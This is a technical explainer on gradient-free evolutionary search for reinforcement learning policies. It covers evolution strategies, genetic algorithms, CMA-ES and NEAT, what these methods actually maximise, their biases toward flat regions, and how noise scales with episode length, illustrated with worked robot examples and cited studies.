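# Gradient-free evolutionary search for reinforcement learning policies and its biases

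## Training a policy without backpropagation

Evolutionary search trains a decision-making system by changing its parameters at random, running each altered version on the whole task, and keeping or averaging the versions that scored well. It is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards instead of examples of the right answer. Most reinforcement learning with neural networks depends on backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected the output. Evolutionary search does not need backpropagation because it uses only each version's score.

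### A robot in a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room to reach a door. At every step it reads its distance sensors and then turns left, turns right or rolls forward. Its policy, the rule that maps readings to moves, is a small neural network, so changing the network's weights changes how the robot drives. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the door or runs out of time. The robot gets 10 points for reaching the door and loses 1 for each collision, and its total for the attempt is the episode return. A robot that hits two chairs and then reaches the door has a return of 8.

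Many learners maximise something other than this plain sum. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 1999) gives two common definitions of cumulative reward, the sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps and the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. To a robot twenty steps away, the 10 points at the door are worth about 1.2 with γ = 0.9 and about 8.2 with γ = 0.99.

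The usual way to train such a network is with a policy gradient. The network outputs a probability for each move, the robot draws its moves from those probabilities, and backpropagation then finds the weight changes that make the well-rewarded moves more likely. The robot discovers new behavior only through this random choice of moves. An evolutionary method instead changes the weights at random once, before the episode starts, and uses the altered network for the whole episode. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes the two approaches as adding noise in action space and in parameter space.

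Evolutionary methods also assign credit differently from methods that learn from individual moves. A reward can depend on many earlier moves, and the latter have to divide the credit among them, while an evolutionary method gives the whole score to the whole policy. As Moriarty and colleagues explain, bad moves disappear only because policies that contain them leave fewer offspring. Poole and Mackworth, in the *Evolutionary Algorithms* section of their textbook, consider this a serious waste of experience, because a robot that drives into a wall could learn from that move, but an evolutionary method evaluates only the whole episode, after it ends.

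### One generation

The basic cycle is to vary, run, score and select. In the textbook *Neuroevolution*, Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) start with 100 random sets of weights for one network. They try each set on the task, keep the best 20, replace the other 80 with altered copies and mixtures of those 20, and repeat. If the task involves luck, one episode is a poor guide to how good a policy is, so the usual remedy is to average each policy's score over several episodes.

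A small example from Moriarty and colleagues shows how little information the cycle uses. An agent starts in the corner of a five-by-five grid, moves only right or down, and collects the number written in each square until it leaves the grid. A policy is a list of 25 moves, one per square, so there are about 33 million possible policies. Five sample policies score 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16, and 17 is the best possible. If a policy's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, the best of the five has a 28% chance at each draw and the worst 13%. The method then cuts two parent lists at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other (crossover). It occasionally changes a single move (mutation), but it never records which squares had low numbers.

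The score may jump, stay flat over wide regions, or come from a simulator whose workings nobody can write as a formula. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, calls this the black-box setting, where the search method can test any point but receives only that point's value.

### What varies and what survives

In a genetic algorithm, some individuals survive from one generation to the next. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a deliberately simple version to train networks that play Atari video games. Each generation had about a thousand networks. The top scorers became parents, and the algorithm made each child by copying a random parent and adding Gaussian noise to all of its weights. The best network of the previous generation passed through unchanged. Because a lucky episode could make the wrong network look best, the researchers ran the ten leading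 candidates for 30 more episodes each before choosing. They left out crossover, which genetic algorithms traditionally include. The networks had more than four million weights, and many researchers had expected such a simple method to fail at that size.

An evolution strategy (ES), in the form that Salimans and colleagues made popular, maintains a single set of weights, the centre. At each step, it makes many copies of the centre, adds random noise to each, and scores them. It then moves the centre toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly, and discards the copies. The noise scale σ, the standard deviation of the random change to each weight, stays fixed throughout. In the simplest textbook form, which Risi and colleagues describe, the centre jumps to the single best copy, and the search easily gets stuck on a mediocre solution.

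Hansen's CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also adjusts the shape of the cloud. It moves the centre to a weighted average of the best points, stretches the cloud along the directions in which good points lay, and widens or narrows the whole cloud as the search goes on. The search therefore carries a probability distribution from one generation to the next, including what it has learned about which parameters should change together. This is computationally demanding because the table of pairwise relations grows with the square of the number of parameters. Risi and colleagues recommend the method for fewer than a thousand parameters and find it usable up to about ten thousand, if the user is patient.

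Neuroevolution methods evolve neural networks, and some change the wiring as well as the weights. The best known is NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) introduced in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. It begins with minimal networks and adds neurons and connections through mutation. A new connection usually lowers the score at first, so ordinary selection would remove it before later mutations could tune its weight. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mainly with others in its species. On a standard test, balancing poles on a moving cart, NEAT learned five times faster than a leading method with fixed wiring.

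The name "random search" covers two procedures. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) pick random directions in parameter space, try a small step forwards and backwards along each, and move in proportion to the difference in score. This is nearly ES, which they describe as the same algorithm with complicated additions. With three modest refinements, their method trained linear policies, with no neural network, to state-of-the-art scores on simulated walking tasks. Such and colleagues use the name for a cruder baseline that guesses policies at random and reports the best. Their genetic algorithm always beat this baseline, but the baseline beat ES on 3 of 13 Atari games and A3C, a well-known policy-gradient method, on 6. They suspect that local optima or noisy gradient estimates held those methods back. Some of these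 games may also be easier to solve by guessing than their reputation suggests, so a good score on any one of them may not mean much.

Population-based training (PBT) combines gradient descent with evolutionary selection. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train several networks in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). From time to time, the algorithm replaces a poorly performing network's weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one, randomly perturbs the hyperparameters, and resumes training. In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning, another hybrid, introduced in 2018 and described by Risi and colleagues, an evolving population supplies experience to one gradient learner, and the algorithm periodically copies that learner's weights back into the population.

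### In what sense ES is gradient-free

A gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the score fastest. Backpropagation calculates it exactly when every step of the function has a known derivative. ES receives only the score, without the derivatives of the steps that produced it, so it compares scores instead. If the robot does better when the weights shift slightly in one direction, and worse when they shift in the opposite direction, the score slopes upward in the first direction. Averaging many such comparisons gives an estimate of the gradient.

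Researchers therefore use "gradient-free" in two ways. Salimans and colleagues refer to the "gradient-free nature of ES" because it doesn't use backpropagation, though they derive its gradient estimate in the same paper. Such and colleagues classify ES as gradient-based because it follows an estimated gradient, and reserve "truly gradient-free" for methods like their genetic algorithm. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a recent paper on language models, also describes ES as approximating a gradient by randomly perturbing the weights.

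The stricter usage is more informative because it helps predict how a method will behave. ES follows a local slope, as a policy gradient method does, so both can fail on a plateau or where the slope is misleading. A genetic algorithm doesn't follow a slope, so it can keep a good individual it happened to find even if all the nearby ones are bad.

Skipping backpropagation has practical benefits under either definition. Salimans and colleagues estimate that it removes about two thirds of the computation per episode, and potentially a larger share of the memory. It also makes the work easy to divide among machines. If all machines have the random seeds in advance, each can reconstruct the noise the others used and has to send only its own score.

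### From the 1970s to language models

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies (ES) in Germany and published the standard early accounts in 1973 and 1977. Rechenberg coined the term "evolution strategy". John Holland's book on genetic algorithms appeared in 1975. The core of ES has since reappeared under other names, including simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, parameter-exploring policy gradients and zero-order gradient estimation. Mania and colleagues say it is at least fifty years old and that several communities have rediscovered it.

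Neuroevolution became a field in the late 1980s. Through the 1990s, researchers typically applied it to small control tasks, such as pole balancing and robot arms, using networks of a few dozen neurons. NEAT belongs to that tradition. Deep reinforcement learning then drew most of the attention until 2017, when Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that plain ES could perform comparably on the same benchmarks. On 1,440 processor cores, ES trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes, compared with about eleven hours on a single 18-core machine. On Atari, it beat the published A3C results in 23 games and lost in 28. The speed came from parallel hardware, but ES needed three to ten times as much data as A3C to match it on most games. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues and PBT both followed within the year.

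In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is the policy, writing one response is an episode, and the grade for that response is the return. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to all the weights of models with billions of parameters, which most researchers had thought far too many for it. They describe this as the first success of its kind, though *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) lists several forerunners: a 2023 method that fine-tuned language models with a single random perturbation per update, a 2024 method that ran ES on small add-on matrices, and a 2025 method that used CMA-ES to tune a limited set of values inside such add-ons. Qiu and colleagues' new contribution was to search the full set of weights at that size, without first reducing it.

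### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers who compare these methods often call one or another of them biased, and the word has three separate meanings.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, so that collecting more data does not correct it. Salimans and colleagues warn that discounting biases a policy gradient in this sense if actions have long-lasting effects. A robot that learns with γ = 0.9 will undervalue a detour whose reward comes forty steps later, however many episodes it sees. Whether an estimate is biased also depends on what it is meant to estimate. Mania and colleagues note that their update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed objective, the return averaged over the random changes to the weights. It is a biased estimate of the gradient of the unperturbed policy's return, though the two gradients are close when the changes are small.

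Bias can also mean a preference among solutions that score the same. If passing the table on the left and passing it on the right both earn 10 points, something in the search, rather than the reward, determines which one the policy learns. Moriarty and colleagues use "search bias" more broadly, for the effects of how the designer encodes policies and which mutations the method allows, since these choices also affect which good solutions the search can reach at all. The choice of method may matter too. Salimans and colleagues saw ES produce humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, gaits that never appeared with TRPO, the policy-gradient method they compared it with.

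Finally, a training process may favour effects that its designer did not intend. This can happen in PBT because the score that decides which network gets copied need not be the function that each network learns to maximise. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it often is. But suppose a designer builds robots that learn only from the reward of the next move. Each evening, the designer compares the robots' total rewards for the day and replaces the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest. A robot that pushes chairs out of its path will have easier runs for the rest of the day, so the evening selection will favour it, even though the designer never intended the robots to move furniture. An unbiased estimate of the day's total does not prevent this, because the robot that moves chairs really does score higher.

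## What evolution strategies maximise

An evolution strategy optimises the average return of the policies that its noise can produce around the current one. This average, called the smoothed objective, can be far below the current policy's own return, and the weights that maximise it may differ from those that maximise the return of a single policy without noise.

### The objective and its slope

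Let θ be the list of a policy's weights and F(θ) the expected episode return of that policy. Let ε be a list of independent random numbers, one per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The smoothed objective is

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

where E stands for the average over all draws of ε.

The perturbed weights x = θ + σε follow a normal distribution centred on θ, with a density proportional to exp(−‖x − θ‖² / 2σ²). J adds up F(x) over every possible x, counting each in proportion to this density. Moving θ doesn't change F at any given x. It changes only the density, whose derivative with respect to θ is the density itself times (x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ = σε, that factor equals ε/σ, and so

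∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε].

The formula contains returns and noise but not F's derivative. Salimans and colleagues derive the formula by applying the identity behind REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient method, to the policy's weights instead of its actions.

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for reaching the door and nothing otherwise, and it reaches the door only if one particular weight is above zero. The return is flat on both sides of zero, so its slope doesn't show which way to move the weight. With σ = 0.5 and the weight at −0.5, about 16% of the copies land above zero. J is then about 1.6, and it rises at about 4.8 points per unit as the weight increases. For yes-or-no rewards like this, *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the slope of J can change by at most 2/σ² per unit of distance. At σ = 0.001 that limit is two million,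 which seems to rule out the learning rates that work in practice. According to the paper, those rates work because the limit describes the worst possible curvature, while average curvature is much milder.

Policy-gradient methods also maximise a smoothed objective, but they average the return over random actions, while ES averages it over random weights. The two gradient estimates respond differently to long episodes. A policy-gradient learner can usually make its actions less random as it improves, but ES with a fixed σ keeps perturbing its weights by the same amount. A weight that needs a precise value therefore lowers the average return throughout training.

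### The algorithm

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Draw n noise vectors ε₁ … εₙ.
2. Run an episode with the weights θ + σεᵢ for each of them, and record the return Fᵢ.
3. Add α · (1/nσ) · ΣFᵢεᵢ to θ, where α is the learning rate.
4. Discard the copies and start again from the new θ.

Among other refinements, Salimans and colleagues use every noise vector twice, once added and once subtracted (mirrored noise). Whatever the two returns have in common cancels, including the return at the centre and any symmetric fall-off around it, leaving the difference between the two directions. Allen, Raisbeck and Lee (2022), in *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original implementation omits the usual factor of ½ for such pairs, which a smaller learning rate can offset. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies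 for LLM Reasoning*, found that mirroring gave no advantage on reasoning tasks for language models, and attributed this to the discrete rewards.

The second refinement replaces returns with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst copy to +0.5 for the best. This removes the influence of outliers and, according to Salimans and colleagues, makes ES less likely to fall into a local optimum early in training.

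The machines share random seeds, so each can generate the same large block of random numbers at the start and take its noise from a random position in that block. Noise vectors from different iterations can overlap, but this caused no trouble.

Normalisation and limits on episode length also affect what ES can learn. On some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen. If all copies behave alike, their returns carry no information about the noise. The researchers solved this by normalising the network's internal signals against a fixed batch of screens, which made early networks more sensitive to small differences in the image. They also capped episode length, for example at twice the current average, so that fast machines would not wait long for slow ones. Allen and colleagues object that the cap favours short episodes, because only their returns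 are counted in full. With a cap, ES maximises only the average return up to the cut-off.

### One update by hand

In this example, the robot that has to reach the door uses a policy with two weights, θ = (0.50, −0.20), and the noise is σ = 0.1. Three mirrored pairs give six episodes, whose returns are made up.

| Noise | Perturbed weights | Return | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +(1.0, 0.5) | (0.60, −0.15) | 8 | 0.3 |
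| −(1.0, 0.5) | (0.40, −0.25) | −4 | −0.5 |
| +(−0.4, 1.2) | (0.46, −0.08) | −1 | −0.1 |
| −(−0.4, 1.2) | (0.54, −0.32) | 7 | 0.1 |
| +(0.6, −1.0) | (0.56, −0.30) | 9 | 0.5 |
| −(0.6, −1.0) | (0.44, −0.10) | −2 | −0.3 |

Within each pair, subtract the lower row's score from the upper row's. The differences are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying each noise vector by its difference and adding up gives

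0.8 · (1.0, 0.5) − 0.2 · (−0.4, 1.2) + 0.8 · (0.6, −1.0) = (1.36, −0.64).

Dividing by nσ = 0.6 gives an estimated slope of (2.27, −1.07). With a learning rate of 0.03, the weights move to about (0.568, −0.232). No copy had these weights, and all six contributed to them, including the three that never reached the door.

With raw returns, the three differences are 12, −8 and 11, and the sum is (21.8, −14.6), which also raises the first weight and lowers the second. If the copy with a return of −4 had instead got stuck in a corner and finished with −100, the ranks would stay the same, and so would the ranked update. The raw sum would become (117.8, 33.4), so that one robot's bad luck would reverse the direction of the change in the second weight.

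With ranks, however, a copy that wins by a thousand points counts no more than one that wins by a single point, so the update no longer estimates the gradient of the average return. For this reason, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used raw scores in a task where the scores contained little noise. *EA4LLM* (2025), which applies ES to language models, supports both ranks and z-scores (each return minus the average, divided by the standard deviation). Ba and colleagues found z-scores to be a key ingredient of effective training. A z-score keeps the relative sizes of the returns, so in the example above it would change the length of the raw update but not its direction, and the jammed robot would still reverse the second weight.

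### A tall narrow peak and a low wide one

Suppose a policy has one weight and its return has two bell-shaped peaks, far apart. The first has height 10 and standard deviation 0.1, and the second has height 6 and standard deviation 1. Without noise, the first peak is better.

Averaging a bell curve of height h and width w over normal noise with standard deviation σ gives another bell curve, of height h · w / √(w² + σ²). At σ = 0.5, the narrow peak shrinks to 10 · 0.1 / √0.26, or about 1.96, and the wide one to 6 / √1.25, or about 5.37, so the wide peak becomes the higher one. At σ = 0.05, the heights are about 8.9 and 6.0, and the narrow peak is still higher. The two are equally high at a σ of about 0.135.

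A policy on the narrow peak scores well, but nearby policies score poorly, and J depends on their scores too. This affects how the peaks rank, but it doesn't guarantee that ES finds the better one, because ES still climbs locally. If the peaks are far apart, it ends on the one whose slope it started on. Blurring also lowers the narrow peak and widens it from 0.1 to about 0.51, so ES can detect it from further away.

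More weights make the effect stronger. If each peak has the same width in every direction, each additional weight multiplies the peak's height by its own constant factor below one. With five weights and σ = 0.05, the narrow peak falls to about 5.7 and the wide one stays close to 6.0, so the wide peak becomes the higher of the two, which did not happen at this noise scale with one weight.

### Where ES and finite differences part ways

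Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) set out to show in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that this preference changes where the search goes. The standard way to estimate a slope without calculus is finite differences, which means changing a parameter by a tiny amount and measuring how the score changes. The researchers designed five two-parameter landscapes and compared ES, at several noise scales, with a finite-difference search.

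| Landscape | ES with wide noise | ES with narrow noise | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut: a hill with its summit flattened to zero | Settles in the middle of the hole (σ = 0.16) | Stays at the edge of the hole (σ = 0.002) | Stay at the edge |
| Narrowing Path: a ridge that thins as it rises | Stops early (σ = 0.12) | Gets further | Reach the end |
| Fleeting Peaks: a rise dotted with small peaks | Passes over them to the top (σ = 0.16) | Sticks on the first (σ = 0.002) | Stick on a small peak |
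| Gradient Gap: a slope broken by a strip of zero reward | Crosses the strip (σ = 0.18) | Stops | Stop |
| Gradient Cliff: the same, with nothing beyond | Stays on the high ground | Stays | Stay |

On the donut, the search with wide noise ends with its centre in the hole, the worst point in the neighbourhood. Most of the copies land on the high ring around the hole, so their average score is excellent, but a user who deployed the centre would get a policy that scores zero. The problem is milder on the narrowing path, where wide noise keeps ES from reaching better policies further along. Wide noise helps on the fleeting peaks and at the gap.

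Ordinary gradient methods often use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, so the researchers tested whether momentum could replace the wide noise. With enough momentum, finite differences crossed the gap, but they also ran over the cliff. ES crossed only where some of its copies had already found reward on the far side. The researchers conclude that no single setting is best on all five landscapes, and they leave open whether real tasks look more like the fleeting peaks or the narrowing path.

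### Shaking the humanoid's weights

Lehman and colleagues tested whether any of this matters for a real network, rather than a two-dimensional drawing, using the simulated humanoid that Salimans and colleagues had taught to walk. They trained the same network, with about 167,000 weights, separately with ES, the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, and the policy-gradient method TRPO. They took ten networks from each method, all with a score near 6,000, which counts as a competent gait.

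They then measured how much each network's score fell when noise was added to its weights. They averaged each network's score over 1,000 episodes, then made 1,000 noisy copies of it and averaged each copy's score over 100 episodes. The robustness score is the median copy's result divided by the original's, so 0.5 means the typical copy scores half as much as the original. At σ = 0.02, the noise scale of ES training, the ES networks were significantly more robust than those from either other method (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm had trained with much smaller mutations (σ = 0.00224) because larger ones too rarely preserved a working gait. Even when its networks were tested with this smaller noise, they were still less robust than the ES networks.

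This is good evidence that ES raises the average over its noise in a large network as well as in a drawing. It is weaker evidence that ES produces robustness in general, because the test repeats the disturbance that ES trained against. The researchers acknowledge that TRPO's search does not use random weight noise, so a low score is not a defect in TRPO. TRPO's networks were also significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's at both noise levels, so something besides the ES objective can produce robustness. All networks received noise of the same absolute size, which affects large weights less than small ones, so differences in weight size could explain part of the gap. Salimans and colleagues shrink the weights slightly at each step to stop them from outgrowing the noise, which should limit this effect in the ES networks.

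### Does ES optimise a distribution?

Lehman and colleagues describe ES as optimising a distribution of policies instead of a single policy. This is correct by definition, because J is an average over a distribution. But ES moves only the centre of the distribution, leaving its spread and shape fixed, and users normally keep only the centre. The description is informative only if optimising J leads to a different policy than optimising F would.

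For small σ, J is approximately F plus σ²/2 times the total curvature, which is the sum of F's second derivatives with respect to each weight. This sum is negative at a peak, so J is lower than F there. If the curvature is the same everywhere, J and F differ by a constant, and ES follows the ordinary gradient of F. The pull towards flat regions comes from differences in curvature between regions. It is proportional to σ², so halving σ reduces it to a quarter.

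The number of weights has the opposite effect, because the curvature term sums over all of them. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* proves that, under mild conditions, ES converges to the plain gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, changing curvature can still affect the update. If it shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit on some smooth functions. These results describe the limit as d grows, so they don't give a threshold for any particular network.

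Zhang, Clune and Stanley measured how closely ES can match gradient descent. They trained an image classifier with 3.3 million weights on handwritten digits, where they could calculate the exact gradient and compare it with the ES estimate. With σ = 0.002 and 10,000 copies per step, the correlation between the two was only 3.9%, yet after 2,000 steps ES classified 97.0% of the test images correctly, against 98.7% for ordinary gradient descent. When the researchers added noise to the exact gradient until its correlation fell to the same level, the learning curve became almost identical to that of ES, including its small fluctuations. At this noise scale, the cloud of perturbed copies therefore has no effect beyond supplying a noisy gradient.

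Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) take the objection further in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*. In many dimensions nearly all random vectors have about the same length, so the copies lie on a thin shell of radius about σ√d instead of filling a ball. For the humanoid network that radius is about 8.2, with a spread of about 0.014. Finite differences divide each change in score by the length of the step. If every step has the same length, they divide by a constant and move in the same direction as ES. Whether that direction is also the true gradient depends on whether σ is small. Raisbeck and colleagues suspect that it usually is, and that ES succeeds because it approximates the ordinary gradient.

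The proof is sound, but it applies to finite differences with steps as large as the ES noise. Lehman and colleagues compared ES with finite differences that used tiny steps, so the two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. If large steps lead to robust regions, they should do so whether the method is called ES or finite differences. An experiment by Allen and colleagues fits this reading. They ran both methods with σ = 0.02 on four simulated robots, with ten random seeds each, and finite differences had the higher average score on all four. The margin was large on the one-legged hopper (3,314 against 1,813) and modest on the other three, where PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, beat both by a wide margin. Finite differences had twice as many independent directions per update as ES, which used half of its episodes on mirrored copies, so their higher scores do not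 show which objective is better.

When solutions along a ridge score the same, the ordinary gradient along it is zero, so even a slight preference for flatness can bias the search towards one of them. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for a close relative of ES that compares two points at a time. On convex and sufficiently smooth functions, the method approaches the flattest optimal solution, meaning the one with the least total curvature.

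Language models are a more complicated case. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game, using 30 copies per step and a noise scale of σ = 0.001. They saved the model at intervals and added noise of various sizes to each saved version. Before training, noise hardly changed the average score. After 100 steps it consistently lowered the score, and after 500 steps the effect was stronger. On Sudoku, copies with noise at the training scale then scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model.

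The gap between centre and copies widened while the centre improved, which shows that ES can make a policy much better at a task and more sensitive to noise at the same time. If the search for robust regions dominated, the gap would probably have stayed small. The finding does not rule out a pull towards flatness, however, because noise also does less damage to the performance of a model that has not yet learned the task.

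The researchers used such wide noise because it made the real differences between copies measurable. At σ = 0.0001 some copies did beat the centre, but training progressed much more slowly because small irregularities in the score hid those differences. Lehman and colleagues make a similar point about the humanoid, whose score varies so much from episode to episode that it would hide the effect of small changes to the weights. They took their σ of 0.02 from Salimans and colleagues, who had chosen it for performance. In both cases people chose the noise level for other reasons, and the robustness pressure came with it.

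### Averaging against picking the best

A method that keeps only the single best individual selects for the highest score rather than the average. With the centre on the narrow peak of the earlier example and σ = 0.5, about 16 of 100 copies land within 0.1 of the summit. Each of those scores more than 6, which is higher than any score on the wide peak, and the best of the hundred scores almost 10. Selection by maximum therefore favours the narrow peak, although the average copy there scores only about 2. A genetic algorithm that always carries its best individual forward unchanged can keep that position however badly the individual's offspring score.

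Genetic algorithms can also favour robustness, but indirectly. As Lehman and colleagues note, if mutations are large and the best individual is not automatically carried into the next generation, a fragile individual leaves few good offspring and its line dies out. The strength of this effect depends on the mutation size and the selection rule, whereas ES maximises the average over neighbours directly.

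When Dailey and colleagues tested the difference, all or nearly all of the copies scored below the centre through most of training, yet the centre still improved. The update uses only relative scores, so it is enough for some copies to do less badly than others. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some copies do better than the centre. An older strategy that accepts a mutated copy only if it beats its parent would have stopped improving. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the centre towards the best of the 30 copies, with the step shortened to the length of a normal ES update. The model still improved, but significantly less than with the weighted average.

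### Weight noise and new situations

A policy that survives noise in its weights will not necessarily cope with an unfamiliar room. Suppose that the robot has a rear sensor that always read zero in training because nothing ever stood behind it. The weights attached to that sensor then had no effect on any return. The policy is therefore perfectly robust to noise in them, but training provided no information about what they should be. The first time something does stand behind the robot, these weights will influence its steering in an arbitrary way.

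Lehman and colleagues suggest that networks in robust regions may also tolerate noise in the environment or new opponents, but they leave both questions to future work. Some theory supports a connection. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a 2025 proof by Lee and Yoon about policies at a flat maximum, where no small change to the weights lowers return by more than a fixed amount. Such a policy also tolerates small changes to its actions. The proof assumes that the policy adds normal noise of fixed size to its actions, and that small weight changes can produce any small change of action. A small change of action is then equivalent to a small change to the weights, which the policy already tolerates. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) cites Lee and Yoon for robustness to uncertain states and rewards as well. Whether smoothing also protects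 against a reward that is wrong in the first place is a separate question.

These results concern disturbances around familiar behavior, so the rear sensor remains a counterexample to the broader hope. They also require a maximum that is flat in the proof's sense, which limits the loss for every small change of the weights, including the most harmful one. ES doesn't guarantee this, because it raises the average over random changes, and a random change to 167,000 weights almost never points in the few directions that do the most damage.

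## Scoring whole episodes and the weight of long-term rewards

An evolutionary method that scores a policy by its undiscounted episode return gives a reward on the last step the same weight as one on the first. This weighting is part of what the search maximises, and a policy gradient without discounting shares it. Salimans and colleagues also claim that the ES gradient estimate does not become noisier merely because an episode has more steps, which affects how much data the search needs. The undiscounted policy gradient lacks this second property, but ES keeps it even when run on a discounted return, which gives later rewards less weight.

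### One point now or a hundred later

Suppose the robot starts next to a charger. Docking there earns 1 point and ends the episode. If the robot drives past, it reaches the door after 500 steps and earns 100 points. With γ = 0.99, the reward at the door is worth only 100 · 0.99⁵⁰⁰ at the start, or about 0.66, so a learner that maximises the discounted sum docks. A search on episode return compares 1 with 100, so it favours a policy that drives to the door.

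The discounted choice is very sensitive to γ. The two options are equally good at γ ≈ 0.9908, and at γ = 0.999 the door is worth about 61 points. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth less than an immediate reward of 1 if it is more than 458 steps away.

The full weight on late rewards comes from the score, not from the evolutionary procedure. A designer can give ES the discounted return as its score, and the resulting policy will then dock at the charger. A designer can also run a policy gradient with γ = 1, but few do so on long tasks, because discounting reduces noise as well as expressing a preference for early rewards.

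Counting late rewards in full is a bias only if the designer wanted a short horizon. For example, a designer who wants a robot to attend only to the next few seconds will get the wrong robot from a search on episode return, however accurate the search's estimates are. But if the designer wants the robot to reach the door, a learner that discounts late rewards is biased. Episode return also has a horizon, since it leaves out everything after the last step, although selection among learners that keep running can still reward effects that cross episode boundaries.

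### Why extra steps add noise to a policy gradient

In its simplest form, a policy gradient estimate from one episode of H steps is

(R − b) · (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H).

R is the return and b is a baseline, usually a typical return, which reduces noise. Each uₜ is the direction in weight space that makes the action at step t more likely. After a better-than-usual episode, the update makes all H actions more likely, including the useless ones. The corresponding ES estimate is

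(R − b) · ε/σ,

with a single noise vector ε for the whole episode.

If the return depends only weakly on any single action, the variance of each estimate is roughly the variance of R times the variance of the second factor. For the policy gradient, that factor is a sum of H terms. Each uₜ averages to zero over the random choice of action, whatever happened earlier in the episode, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If those variances are similar, their sum is about H times the variance of one term. For ES, the second factor has variance 1/σ² per weight, regardless of episode length.

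By this argument, a robot that makes 2,000 decisions per episode needs about 100 times as many episodes as one that makes 20 to get an equally precise policy gradient. ES needs the same number of episodes for both, but the longer episodes take 100 times as long to run, so ES also needs more total experience.

Salimans and colleagues assume that the policy gradient is plain REINFORCE with a good baseline, that both methods explore about equally, and that single actions correlate weakly with the return, which they consider true of any hard problem. Practitioners rarely use such a plain policy gradient. They discount future rewards or train a critic, a second network that predicts the return from each state. Both techniques reduce the number of steps that contribute noise, but both can bias the gradient estimate.

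The argument also holds the variance of R fixed while H grows, and this is often unrealistic. If every step adds some independent luck, the variance of the return is itself proportional to H. The same calculation then gives different results for the two cases:

| Method | One reward at the end, equally variable at any length | Independent luck at every step |
|---|---|---|
| ES on episode return | Noise stays constant | Grows with H |
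| Policy gradient, full return for every action | Grows with H | Grows with H² |
| Policy gradient, later rewards discounted at γ = 0.99 | Levels off at about 50 times the noise of one step | Grows with H |

ES keeps an advantage of a factor of H over the undiscounted policy gradient in both columns, but it has no advantage in growth rate over the discounted one. However, discounting introduces bias, because actions early in a long episode get almost no credit for the reward at the end.

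*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the derivation for language models that act over many turns. It does not claim that the total noise of ES is independent of task length, because longer tasks can also make rewards rarer. A model that gets each turn right 95% of the time completes 77% of five-turn tasks but only 46% of fifteen-turn tasks. Once success is rare enough, most of the perturbed copies score zero and the update has little information to use.

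The most direct test of the claim uses the Atari game Pong. Salimans and colleagues had the agent choose a new action on every frame, or on every second, third or fourth frame. Acting on every frame requires about four times as many decisions per game as acting on every fourth, which should make a plain policy gradient about four times as noisy. ES learned about equally fast in all four settings and converged after around 100 updates. The test covers one game and a fourfold range of action frequencies, with no policy-gradient runs at the same settings. Pong also awards a point after every rally, so the test concerns how often the agent acts and provides little evidence about long delays.

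Their comparison of ES with TRPO on simulated robots gave mixed results. To match the score TRPO reached after five million steps, ES needed 0.3 times as many steps on a swimming robot and 0.6 times as many on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, but about seven times as many on the one-legged hopper and eight times as many on a two-legged walker. The swimmer and the half-cheetah always run for the full episode, while the hopper's and walker's episodes end when the robot falls. This fits the idea that ES does relatively well on long episodes, but the four tasks differ in many other ways.

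### Limits on the number of samples

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, proved upper limits on how many samples each kind of search needs:

- noise in the parameters: O(d²/ε³)
- noise in the actions: O(p²H⁴/ε⁴)

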